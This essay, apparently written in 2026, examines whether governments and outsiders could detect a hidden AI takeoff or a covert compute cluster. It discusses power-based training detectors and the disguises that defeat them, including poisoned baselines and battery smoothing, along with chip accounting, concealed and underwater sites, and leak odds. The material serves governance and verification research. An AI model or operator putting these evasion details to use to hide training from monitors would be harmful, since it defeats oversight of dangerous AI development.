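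Satellite companies make bolder claims about heat. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) advertises thermal images at 3.5-metre resolution that show when a data center starts running, often days or weeks before the public announcement, and how its heat changes with the workload. It is a sales page and gives no accuracy figures. It also promises coverage in any weather, which is doubtful because clouds block thermal infrared.

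The claim about start dates is plausible. Epoch AI sometimes uses thermal images from drones to find out whether a site is operating. A buyer could test SatVu by asking it when several buildings began operating and comparing its answers with the utility's records. That test wouldn't show whether heat can reveal the type of work. SatVu's close-up example is a bitcoin mine in Texas, and the company doesn't claim to tell training from inference. The cooling water would probably smooth out a one-second power cycle before the heat reached the roof.

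### How well classifiers work

Researchers have had good results detecting AI training when they can take readings at the chip. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) recorded nine built-in readings from Nvidia chips once a second, including power, temperature and memory use. Across 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, their classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy. Accuracy fell to between 43 and 87 percent on the hardest disguises, which were absent from the classifier's training data. The classifier also wrongly flagged about 3 percent of other work as training, a rate that would produce roughly 300 false alarms in 10,000 non-training jobs.

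This method suits a cloud provider checking on a customer, because the provider controls the machine that reports the readings. A company that owned its chips could forge the readings. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this problem in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) by clamping their own probe around the power cables of one H200, a successor to the H100. They distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, using five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other tasks.

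The best clue that a chip was training was the update to the model's internal numbers at the end of each training step, which never happens in inference. In the disguise that was hardest to detect, the operator trained only a small add-on to the model and filled the time between updates with inference. The classifier caught this 48 to 88 percent of the time, and adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during an update raised the rate to at least 98 percent. The four disguises tested reduced the operator's training speed by 28 to 69 percent.

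An inspector can also record the work an operator has declared and look for anything different. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, did this on one H200 GPU and detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, with a median delay of three seconds. The method can fail if the reference recording includes hidden training. When Kimpson added 18 short stretches of training to the 340 stretches of permitted work used to set the alarm threshold, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no false alarms that might have revealed the problem.

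All these methods need access to individual chips. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) instead looked for the one-second training cycle in the power draw of a whole site. Their method detected at least 96 percent of undisguised runs in five-minute recordings, with false alarms in 1 percent of recordings without such a run. It needs at least two readings a second, so a billing meter that records one figure every 15 minutes would miss the cycle.

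A 1 percent false-alarm rate means about three false alarms a day at a site that runs only inference. Kimpson and colleagues therefore combined the day's recordings into a single test with a rate of about 0.1 percent. The best disguise they found was to vary the amount of work in each step. It let 13 percent of runs go undetected for a whole day, but in small-scale tests, reaching the same result took 93 percent more compute.

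These figures come from simulated power data, since the researchers had no measurements from a real multi-chip site. The simulations also left out large batteries, which could smooth the power draw measured at the meter without slowing training. Companies may install such batteries anyway to protect the grid.

Outsiders would learn little about a hidden lead even from a perfect training detector. The researchers designed these methods to check agreements that forbid certain training, under which an undeclared run is a violation. But leading AI companies train models openly all the time. Kimpson and colleagues also count small training runs as background, so their detector is built to ignore the kind of work that would make up much of a software takeoff. It mainly targets big runs, which by Epoch AI's estimates take only a small share of research compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*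 (2026) warns that training and inference may become harder to tell apart as the two converge.

Inspectors can also infer little from total power about how much computation took place. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) shows that the same energy can support very different numbers of operations, because the operator controls the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Inspectors can narrow the range if they have more access, for example by re-running the declared work. But even an exact count of operations would not capture gains in software efficiency.

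### Subtracting the known uses

Analysts could also try to work out how much of a company's compute its public products can't account for:

unexplained compute = total compute − compute that known uses need

Inspectors could check what work a data center is doing fairly rigorously if the operator cooperated. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe a system in which the operator declares its jobs, inspectors re-run a sample of them on computers they trust, and power sensors help check that the declared jobs account for all of the site's computing. They think states could eventually rely on such systems, but much of the technology doesn't exist yet. They treat satellite images only as a supplement.

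Without the operator's records, an analyst has to estimate both numbers. Take Anthropic at the end of 2025, when it had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, with a range from 0.8 to 1.7 million. Epoch AI puts its compute spending that year at $4.1 billion for training models and $2.7 billion for inference, so inference took about 40 percent. If the chips divided in the same way, the products needed about 0.5 million H100-equivalents. Suppose an analyst can estimate that need to within 20 percent:

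| Millions of H100-equivalents | Smallest remainder | Central estimate | Largest remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total compute | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Needed for products | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Unexplained | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

The two estimates are unlikely to both be wrong by that much in the directions that add most to the uncertainty. But even if the analyst knew the products' needs exactly, the remainder could still be anywhere from 0.3 to 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That range spans 0.9 million, nine times what a secret project would use if it ran on 100,000 H100-equivalents, the size of the site at the start of the comparison.

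Company accounts give better figures, though in dollars. Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion on serving paying customers. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that free users cost at most another $640 million. At least $5.93 billion, or about two-thirds, therefore went on training, research and internal use. A large remainder is normal for this company and is not evidence of a secret project. The prospectus doesn't show how Anthropic divided the remainder among those uses, and the company describes its compute as one resource shared across all its work.

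The accounts were also out of date by the time they appeared. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, more than in the first half of the year.

The compute needed to run the same products can change quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while their capacity in 8-bit operations, the basis of the H100-equivalent, grew 2.6-fold. At those rates, the same service would need about 43 percent fewer H100-equivalents a year later. An analyst who used last year's ratio of compute to service would overestimate how much compute the products needed and underestimate how much was left for research.

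Better software has the same effect, and a company can keep it secret. If Anthropic had found a way to serve its customers with half the compute, it would have freed about 250,000 H100-equivalents in this example. It could have moved them all to research without changing its prices, service or power consumption. Progress in software would give the company more research compute and make the analyst's estimate less accurate.

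Developers' compute totals are also hard to compare when cloud partners host their models. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* explains that Anthropic pays for this compute, whereas OpenAI didn't before 2026, so the same amount of customer use can count toward one company's total but not another's. The developer may also be unable to move the chips used for this hosting to research.

### Why the list of candidates is short

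Outsiders can't tell what each company is doing with its chips, but they have a good idea of who has large numbers of them. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI as the five developers with the most compute available to them.

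A software takeoff would need a large stock of chips even if it didn't need new ones. The company would need them to run its AI researchers and test their ideas, so a rival with many more chips would have a large advantage. A government looking for a hidden leader could start with about five companies and ask each about its internal models, instead of searching thousands of data centers for an unknown company.

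The list may be getting shorter. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI's computing power has grown about fourfold a year, and Anthropic's probably even faster, while the world's total tripled in 2025. But as the title suggests, others still use much of the world's AI compute. A cloud company could take back some of the chips it rents out, or rent a large block to a customer it doesn't name.

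Knowing who owns a data center is also a poor guide to who uses it. SpaceX rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google, and Epoch AI says it sometimes can't determine who uses a data center, or how much of it they use, even after a thorough analysis of the site. Large rental contracts could usually be traced to a known developer, but the contracts for particular sites are often secret.

The short list is also mainly American. Epoch AI began with American companies because it knows them better, but it intends the category of leading developers to include the top Chinese companies. As far as anyone can tell, the Chinese companies have far fewer chips than the American leaders, which makes them less likely candidates for a software takeoff. That judgement could be wrong if they have many more chips than the records show.

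## How much computing power could be kept out of sight

Covert compute means AI chips whose location, owner or existence is unknown to the people looking for them. Outsiders can roughly estimate how many chips could be in secret data centers at most by taking the total number of AI chips and subtracting those with known owners. Analysts can estimate that total because TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

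### Counting chips

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, do this subtraction with figures from Epoch AI:

| | Millions of AI chips |
|---|---|
| Produced worldwide | 20.2 |
| Traced to the company that owns them | 15.7 |
| Attributed to China, without a named owner | 1.12 |
| Other owners, some of them known smaller companies | 3.36 |

They expect that investigators could also trace much of the last two groups, leaving around a million chips unaccounted for. They use this as an approximate upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. If the chips average about one H100-equivalent each, a cluster of that size would nearly match Anthropic's computing power at the end of 2025. Any real hidden cluster would probably be much smaller, because the missing chips are unlikely to have a single owner.

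The bound is rough because it is a small difference between two large estimates. An error of 5 percent in the production figure alone would raise or lower it by a million chips. The million-chip figure is also a judgement about how many more chips investigators could trace, and elsewhere in the paper Koopmanschap and Barten write that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

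Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is, since a company could buy chips openly and install them in a building that nobody has found. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes a dataset of more than 500 large AI systems, compiled from public information, and estimates that the dataset covers only 10 to 20 percent of those in existence. Most of the others are probably at companies and universities that had no reason to publicize them. If public records miss most ordinary systems, a system's absence from them is weak evidence that someone is hiding it.

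Smuggling shows that many chips can end up in places that don't match their paperwork. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, in violation of American export controls. The median estimate is 660,000, roughly a third of China's total. Indictments and investigative reporting point to nearly 300,000, so more than half of the median estimate is undocumented.

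To match OpenAI alone, which had about 1.7 million chips, a Chinese developer would have to gather well over half of the chips in China, and other Chinese companies would notice the shortage. Epoch AI estimates that the documented 300,000 chips equal about a quarter of what China bought legally or made itself, so that supply was about 1.2 million. Adding the highest smuggling estimate brings China's total to 2.8 million.

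A company could also install smuggled chips in a well-known data center rather than a secret one. Satellite images would show the building and its cooling equipment but not how the chips got there. American officials would then underestimate China's computing power, while the company, and perhaps the Chinese government, would know the real figure.

### How detection falls with size

Chip counts are too coarse to rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents, which would be about half a percent of the world's total. Searchers would have to find the building, and Koopmanschap and Barten examine how small it could be before they failed. Their answer depends mostly on the cooling equipment:

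| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Typical cooling | How unusual it looks in the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same equipment |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43 percent of commercial buildings have them |

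A data center with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of large cooling towers beside it would look out of place. One with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container with nothing distinctive on the outside.

The main test of this reasoning used a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognise data centers in satellite images. It found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten don't say how many larger sites the program found, so it is hard to judge how reliably it detects them.

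Four misses are also weak evidence about small sites. A program that could find half of them would miss four in a row one time in sixteen. The largest site missed was 3.2 megawatts, and the sample contains none between that and 10 megawatts, so detection could start to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure of 10,000 H100-equivalents depends on this single analysis. They note that the analysis shows that detection is possible at that size but does not establish the smallest site searchers could find, and that intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published ones.

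Electricity records have a similar problem. A data center's demand is high and steady, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, probably an undercount, which is few enough for a government to check one by one. Between 10,000 and 30,000 exceed 0.1 megawatts. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also have steady demand. The United States has at least 137 of these mines, the largest of which can draw up to 500 megawatts. A utility could easily spot a customer using 10 megawatts around the clock but might not know what the power was for.

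All these estimates assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that searchers cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think a site at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal, but they say that researchers have studied concealment too little to be confident about any of this. Their conclusion therefore mostly reflects a lack of evidence and does not estimate how likely it is that such a site exists.

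### Data centers under the sea

Underwater data centers are one of the few hiding places that researchers have examined in detail. They are sealed steel capsules on the seabed, cooled by seawater and supplied with power and data through a cable from the shore. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) considers whether a state could use them to train a leading model on 100,000 H100-equivalents.

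Such a cluster would need 150 to 200 megawatts. The second phase of Microsoft's Project Natick, which ran a capsule of 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, used 0.24 megawatts. Teague and colleagues still consider the power and cooling feasible, because existing submarine cables carry far more electricity than the cluster would need and cold water is plentiful.

Repairs are a much bigger obstacle. When Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, unexpected faults interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a run on 100,000 H100s would stop about every half hour. Technicians often fix these faults by hand, for example by cleaning a fibre-optic connector or plugging it back in, which nobody can do inside a sealed capsule. Natick's servers failed at only about an eighth of the usual rate, partly because Microsoft had filled the capsule with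 nitrogen, but nitrogen doesn't prevent faults in the optical links. A state could install many spare links and chips instead, but this would take considerable money and time.

The capsules would be hard to find once they were running. Teague and colleagues think satellites would probably not detect the heat except in shallow, calm water. Underwater microphones would do slightly better, but analysts might not be able to tell what was making the noise. The best chance of detection would come during construction. Only 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, which require similar pressure vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships can lay the necessary power cables. Those ships normally broadcast their positions.

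Teague and colleagues conclude that the seabed is a less likely hiding place than underground sites or industrial buildings on land, and that only a rich state willing to accept large delays would choose it. That seems right for a large training run. Their case against the seabed is weaker for a software takeoff, in which much of the computing would go to smaller experiments and to AI agents working separately. A failed server would stop only one experiment or a few agents, and the rest would keep running.

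### What two governments could find together

Governments with access to company records could account for far more chips than outside researchers can. The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, examined this case in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to monitor each other's AI chips. Its Covert Project Supplement estimates how many chips one side could hide. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), whose author also wrote some of the scenario, describes the main results.

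The estimate assumes that the two governments jointly control the supply of new chips and send inspectors to the companies that design and make them. The governments find existing chips partly by looking for giant data centers and partly by following the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The forecasters think this would locate 98.5 percent of existing chips. As a worst case, they assume that one government is cheating, has hidden the other 1.5 percent, and is using it to develop the most dangerous military AI it can. They calculate that this project would take more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive advantage.

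A small percentage can still be a lot of chips. Of today's 20.2 million, 1.5 percent is about 300,000. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, published in 2025, projected 100 million H100-equivalents worldwide by the end of 2027. At that level, 1.5 percent would be 1.5 million, more than Anthropic had at the end of 2025. Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with Kokotajlo gives a similar share, with about 99 percent of AI computing power in large data centers that governments could declare to each other and about 1 percent elsewhere. According to the summary, a covert project on smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones.

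The 98.5 percent figure is also weak evidence of how much could be traced without an agreement. Epoch AI had traced 78 percent of chips to an owner and a smaller share to a building. Closing most of the gap to 98.5 percent would require inspections and private sales records, which a government could demand from companies in its own country but not easily from companies in a rival country.

To win, a covert project would have to stay undetected and also progress fast enough. The AI Futures Project puts the chance of both at less than 10 percent in its scenario and concludes that the strategy wouldn't be worth trying. A reader of the group's blog objected that China might gain by joining the agreement and cheating even if its secret project never succeeded, because the agreement would slow the United States down. This objection is a good reason to expect more attempts, but it doesn't make any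 one attempt more likely to work.

Both the decade and the 10 percent depend heavily on software. Astral Codex Ten warns that AI that takes a city-sized data center to train today might later need only a university laboratory's hardware. An agreement could then no longer rely on finding the chips, because anyone might have a few hidden supercomputers.

### How software makes small clusters more useful

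Suppose that in October 2026 a developer needs 100,000 H100s for three months to train a model with some dangerous ability. As software improves, the same ability takes less computation, so a smaller cluster can train the model in the same time:

| Yearly software improvement | Chips needed after one year | Chips needed after two years | Time until 10,000 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.23-fold | 45,000 | 20,000 | 34 months |
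| 3-fold | 33,000 | 11,000 | 25 months |
| 10-fold | 10,000 | 1,000 | 12 months |

The first row uses the low estimate from experiments on how efficiency gains grow with scale, the second uses the rate that many older studies assumed, and the third uses a guess published by Epoch AI. At the middle rate, a cluster of 10,000 H100s would be enough by November 2028. The power needed would fall from 130 megawatts to about 13, which is close to the level at which satellite detection may start to fail.

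Better chips would shrink the site further. With chips as efficient as those Epoch AI expects in Google's fifth Omaha building, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only 2 megawatts, well within the range where Clymer's program missed everything. But a covert project might have trouble getting such chips, because governments can track new production at a few factories much more easily than they can find chips sold years ago. If the project had to keep using old H100s, it could shrink the site only by improving its software.

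The computing requirement might fall more slowly for a hidden cluster than for the industry. Some improvements help more in larger training runs, so a project that moved to a smaller cluster would lose part of the gain. A secret project would also have no customers to supply data, and it couldn't use methods that a leading company had kept to itself. But it could download open models and read published research without revealing that it existed.

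Proposed treaties would have to keep lowering their limits to cover the same abilities. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that limit training runs. The strictest bans runs above 10^24 operations, and the most permissive allow up to 10^27. An H100 can do about 10^15 16-bit operations a second. If training uses 40 percent of that capacity, 1,000 H100s would reach the strictest limit in about a month, and 100,000 would reach the most permissive limit in almost ten months. Enforcing a strict limit therefore requires inspectors to find sites that look like ordinary mid-sized commercial buildings. One of the proposals would monitor clusters of as few as 16 H100s.

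For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to be the first part of enforcement to fail as the computation needed for a dangerous model falls. They think tracking new chips and monitoring known data centers would remain more effective, because inspectors can follow each chip individually, however little computation such a model needs. If governments tracked all new production, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

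A dangerous ability is a fixed target, however, whereas a lead depends on what everyone else can do. Better software also helps the known companies, which have many more chips. In Davidson and Houlden's simulation, full automation makes software progress about 8 times as fast at the median, and the pace rises with the number of chips to the power 0.6. Suppose a hidden project automates all its research while an open company with 1.2 million H100-equivalents still relies on people, and both start with equally good software:

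| Hidden cluster (H100-equivalents) | Pace of its software progress, compared with the open company |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 7.2 times as fast |
| 300,000 | 3.5 times |
| 100,000 | 1.8 times |
| 10,000 | 0.45 times |

With 10,000 H100-equivalents, the hidden project's software would fall behind the company's, even though only the project had automated its research. With 100,000, it would slowly pull ahead. If the company's software doubles every three months, as in the simulation, the project's software would be about twice as good as the company's after four months. But the project would have only a twelfth of the company's chips, so its effective compute would still be about a sixth of the company's. If the company then automated its own research, its software would catch up in roughly two weeks, assuming returns to research stay near 1.

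These figures apply the simulation's equations well beyond the company they describe, so only the rough pattern deserves much trust. A covert cluster small enough to escape a search could become dangerous within a few years, even if it stayed behind the leading companies. To overtake them, it would probably need several hundred thousand H100-equivalents, or a method so much better that the number of chips hardly mattered. A known company could hide a lead without either by keeping its best model to itself.

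## What staff, publications, customers and investors give away

A company that kept its best model to itself would still employ people, sell products and raise money, and outsiders could learn something from each. *Speculating on Secret Intelligence Explosions*, a 2025 essay that its author calls a set of "takes", concludes that a secret takeoff is somewhat unlikely but plausible enough to worry about.

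### Why a company might keep quiet

Rivals that learned of a takeoff might spend more to catch up, and a foreign state might try to steal the model. The company's own government might slow the work, take it over, or demand secrecy for military reasons. The company would also have less reason to show off its best model, because the model would be doing research instead of serving customers.

People who doubt that such a secret could last usually say that hundreds of employees would know it. The essay argues that AI would do most of the work. A small group of researchers could direct thousands of AI workers, which can't go home or change jobs, and the company could record everything the AIs read and write.

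A simple calculation shows how much the size of the group matters. Suppose each person who knows has a 0.1 percent chance of revealing the secret in any month, independently of the others. If n people know for t months, the chance that nobody reveals it is 0.999^(nt):

| People who know | No leak in six months | No leak in two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.2% | almost 0% |
| 300 | 17% | 0.1% |
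| 50 | 74% | 30% |
| 10 | 94% | 79% |

The 0.1 percent is only an illustration, and the people in the group wouldn't act independently, because an alarming discovery could make many of them willing to talk at once. Still, fifty people might well keep quiet through a fast takeoff, even though they could not through a project lasting years.

OpenAI doesn't seem confident that it can keep secrets. When it filed confidentially for a stock-market listing in June 2026, it told the public straight away, explaining, "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it" (Bonifacic, 2026, *OpenAI files SEC paperwork to go public*). But a listing involves outside bankers and lawyers, so more people know about it than would need to know about a research result.

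### Competition and the habit of working in public

One reader of the essay doubted that a takeoff would bring a sudden jump. The reader argued that competition makes a small advantage worth little, since cheap models can do much of the work of expensive ones, and had heard that some Chinese developers prefer to stay one or two steps behind the leaders because copying costs far less. The author replied that progress could be gradual inside a company and still look sudden from outside if models improved faster but releases kept their usual spacing.

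The reader's objection is strongest when the lead is small, because a secretive leader would withhold the models most worth copying. But it does explain why withdrawing from the market would be expensive for a company that wasn't yet sure its research was accelerating.

The reader also thought the evidence so far counted against secrecy, and much of what happened in 2026 supports this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives figures for how much of the company's own code AI writes. Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) quotes Anthropic's view that the best thing is to "socialize the concept". The Information reports that OpenAI sponsored a San Francisco conference on recursive self-improvement, which researchers from Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended.

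The essay's author suggests that companies work in public because some founders enjoy it, a famous product attracts staff, and investors want to see users and revenue. Hiring would matter less once AI could do the research. Founders might also change their minds about working in public when the stakes rose, so the need for money could be the pressure that lasts longest.

### Hiring and departures

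A company whose AI had taken over the research might hire fewer junior researchers or let some go. Anthropic's total headcount has so far grown rapidly even with heavy automation of coding. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, it had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, up about 170 percent in a year. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to the company's code that month.

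The total covers every kind of job, so research hiring could have slowed without affecting it much. Job advertisements would distinguish research jobs from sales jobs, but a freeze on research hiring also has ordinary explanations. According to the essay, a company could describe layoffs as an effort to raise the quality of its team. A freeze would be more suspicious if spending on compute kept rising, because a company only trying to save money would probably cut compute too.

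Rivals can learn more from people who leave. At a turnover of 10 percent a year, a group of fifty would lose two or three members within six months. Even a small project would therefore probably lose someone during a takeoff, but someone who had signed a confidentiality agreement might say nothing useful until the takeoff was over.

### Missing papers

A gap in scientific publications has revealed a secret project before. By the usual account, Georgy Flyorov, a Soviet physicist serving in the air force, visited the university library in Voronezh early in 1942. He and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered in 1940 that uranium nuclei sometimes split without any outside trigger, and he wanted to see how foreign physicists had responded. He found no response in the American journals, and no other new work on fission. Fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics two years earlier, so he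 concluded that the Americans were trying to build a bomb. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to start a Soviet project.

Flyorov was right, but he noticed the gap around a year and a half after American physicists began withholding their papers. By then, Soviet spies had obtained British documents about a uranium bomb. He could infer from the missing papers that a project probably existed, but not how far the Americans had got.

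Looking for scientists who have stopped publishing would work less well on an AI company. Physicists had published freely on fission before they stopped, whereas AI companies already keep many of their methods secret for commercial reasons. The physicists missing from the journals in 1942 were also well known. If AI agents did most of the research in a takeoff, they would have no earlier publications for anyone to miss. An analyst could still watch for well-known researchers who stopped publishing on one subject while staying at the same company, but a fast takeoff might finish in the several months it would take for the gap to look unusual.

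### Releases, prices and limits on use

Suppose a company releases a new model every three months. If its software doubles in efficiency every six months, efficiency rises about 1.4-fold between releases. If the doubling time falls to a month, it rises eightfold. Customers would notice a jump that large, but up to three months after the company did.

A company that wanted to avoid attention could release a model weaker than its best. The essay's author thinks it might use its better methods to make small, cheap models that matched its rivals' leading products, and keep most of its chips for research. Outsiders would then see competitive products improving at an ordinary rate.

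Falling prices are hard to interpret because competition and better chips can also cause them. A company whose software became more efficient could also keep its prices and take the savings as profit, which its accounts might show. Saini and Wang, in *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs*, put Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026 at about $16.3 billion, so the $2.38 billion it spent on serving paying customers was about 15 percent of revenue. A sudden fall in that share, with no change in prices or chips, would suggest that the company had found much more efficient software, but it wouldn't show whether research in general was speeding up.

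Limits on who may use a model are easy to see, but companies set them for several reasons. In November 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. It offers Mythos only to organisations that it has vetted for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). Outsiders know that Mythos exists and can study Fable, but they would have no such evidence of a model that no customer had heard of.

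Tighter usage limits for everyone might mean that the company was moving chips from customers to research, or equally that it had more customers than it could serve. Anthropic's third-quarter results are similarly ambiguous. CNN Chile's *Anthropic suma ingresos por US$ 33.242 millones a septiembre* reports that the company bought $5 billion of short-term computing capacity at much higher prices than it pays under its multi-year contracts. That purchase and $2 billion in non-cash charges for its donation programme turned a second-quarter operating profit of $974 million into a third-quarter loss of $567 million.

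A company in a takeoff would have good reason to pay such prices, because each extra chip would speed up research that was already accelerating. But Anthropic's revenue grew by 47 percent in one quarter, so it may have needed the chips to serve customers. Because the company runs all its chips as a single pool, outsiders can't tell from the purchase whether the chips were for research or for customers.

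### Paying for a takeoff

The essay's rough guess is that a takeoff would cost between $10 billion and $100 billion, though it treats anything from $70 million to $2 trillion as plausible. For comparison, it cites the Gorgon gas project in Australia, which energy companies financed privately for $54 billion. An AI company could cover part of the cost by selling older models, or by giving a few rich customers, such as quantitative trading firms, limited access to better ones.

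Anthropic could now pay a bill in the middle of that range without raising outside money. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its commitments were nearly all for compute and infrastructure, and $69.8 billion of them fell due within twelve months. Its other operating costs were running at about $21 billion a year. If all its revenue stopped, the cash would last about 17 months, even without the money from its November share sale. That is longer than the thousandfold software gain in the earlier example, which took a little over six months.

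OpenAI depends more on investors. Sostav's *Выручка OpenAI в третьем квартале составила $10 млрд*, a Russian report citing the Wall Street Journal, puts its operating loss for the third quarter at $10.9 billion. The $11 billion it had just raised would cover about one more quarter like that. OpenAI therefore has to keep persuading investors, and evidence of a takeoff would be very persuasive. It could show them the evidence in confidence, but its private figures still reached a newspaper.

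Investors will also back the idea of self-improving AI. The Information lists the start-up Recursive Superintelligence, which raised $650 million to build a system as smart as "50,000 PhDs". Anthropic spends that much on compute and infrastructure in about six days, so start-ups with this much funding are unlikely to carry out a hidden takeoff unless they find a far cheaper method.

### What the listing documents disclose

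Anthropic has disclosed its finances publicly, while OpenAI's filing is still confidential. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft prospectus to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American stock-market regulator, on 1 June 2026, published a version on 26 October and listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026, citing AI safety. Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* reports that the company is preparing to list in 2027.

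The most relevant passage in Anthropic's prospectus appeared only in the amended version of 2 November. *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic added that it might soon reach its own threshold for dramatic progress driven by AI. Anthropic based this on internal measurements and expectations for its next models, and had not found that any existing model had reached it. According to SiliconANGLE, the threshold is twice the pace of progress before AI sped it up.

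The public learned something about models that nobody outside Anthropic could test. The passage contains no scores or dates, so it doesn't show how large Anthropic's lead might be, or whether it has one. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had been slow to notice some past accelerations and might be slow again. An investor who relied on the company to announce a takeoff would have to allow for a delay in noticing it as well as any deliberate silence.

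Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads "closing the loop", or getting AI to build better AI, as Anthropic's core business plan, and notes the company's claim that it will otherwise lose to its rivals. This weakens the essay's case for secrecy, because a company that sells shares on the promise of self-improving AI has a reason to report progress towards it. The same incentive gives sceptics a reason to discount those reports, and 凤凰网 remarks that some will take the warning for publicity.

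Anthropic's financial figures came late. Results for the quarter that began on 1 July appeared on 2 November, four months later. In the earlier example with r = 1.2, software improved 32-fold in that time. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s S-1* adds that the table of contractual obligations was blank in the confidential draft, five confidential amendments and the first public version, so even the regulator's staff, who had the drafts for months, would have found no figures in it. The amendment of 2 November disclosed about $320 billion in obligations. Counting contracts signed after September, Anthropic put its total commitments at $895.4 billion.

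Anthropic now has to report every quarter, and its share price gives outsiders a noisy daily measure of what investors believe. On the first day, the shares opened at $111.50, about a third above the $83 offering price. Outsiders could easily miss a rise caused by rumours of a research breakthrough among swings of that size.

### What a whistleblower would have to show

An employee could reveal directly what outsiders would otherwise have to infer from these signals. According to the essay, a bare statement probably wouldn't work, because if a researcher posted that the intelligence explosion had begun, many people would dismiss it as more AI hype. The essay suggests that people might be slightly more likely to believe a claim that an AI had caused real-world harm.

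In the replies, one reader proposed stronger evidence, such as the results of the AI's research, logs of it working on its own, or a large amount of internal correspondence. Logs could show what a model could do on one day, and correspondence could show what senior staff believed. But to show that progress was speeding up, a whistleblower would need a series of dated test scores from several models. METR's evaluators had access to such material for eleven weeks and still could only place Anthropic's speed-up between 1.3 and 3 times.

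Outsiders would need to trust a leaker less if they could check the leaked result, such as a proof of an open mathematical problem. Such a result would be good evidence of a hidden capability but only weak evidence of a hidden acceleration. According to another reply, employees who might one day need to speak out should decide in advance what they would have to see, whom they would tell and what that person would find convincing. Their legal protection would also affect whether they spoke out.

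Employees who have spoken out so far have mostly given general warnings. Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, said in January 2025 that the pace of AI development terrified him. Three months later, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a court brief supporting Elon Musk's challenge to the company's restructuring. Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter warning that the world was in peril. These warnings covered the employees' fears or their company's conduct, but included no internal measurements of how fast AI was improving.

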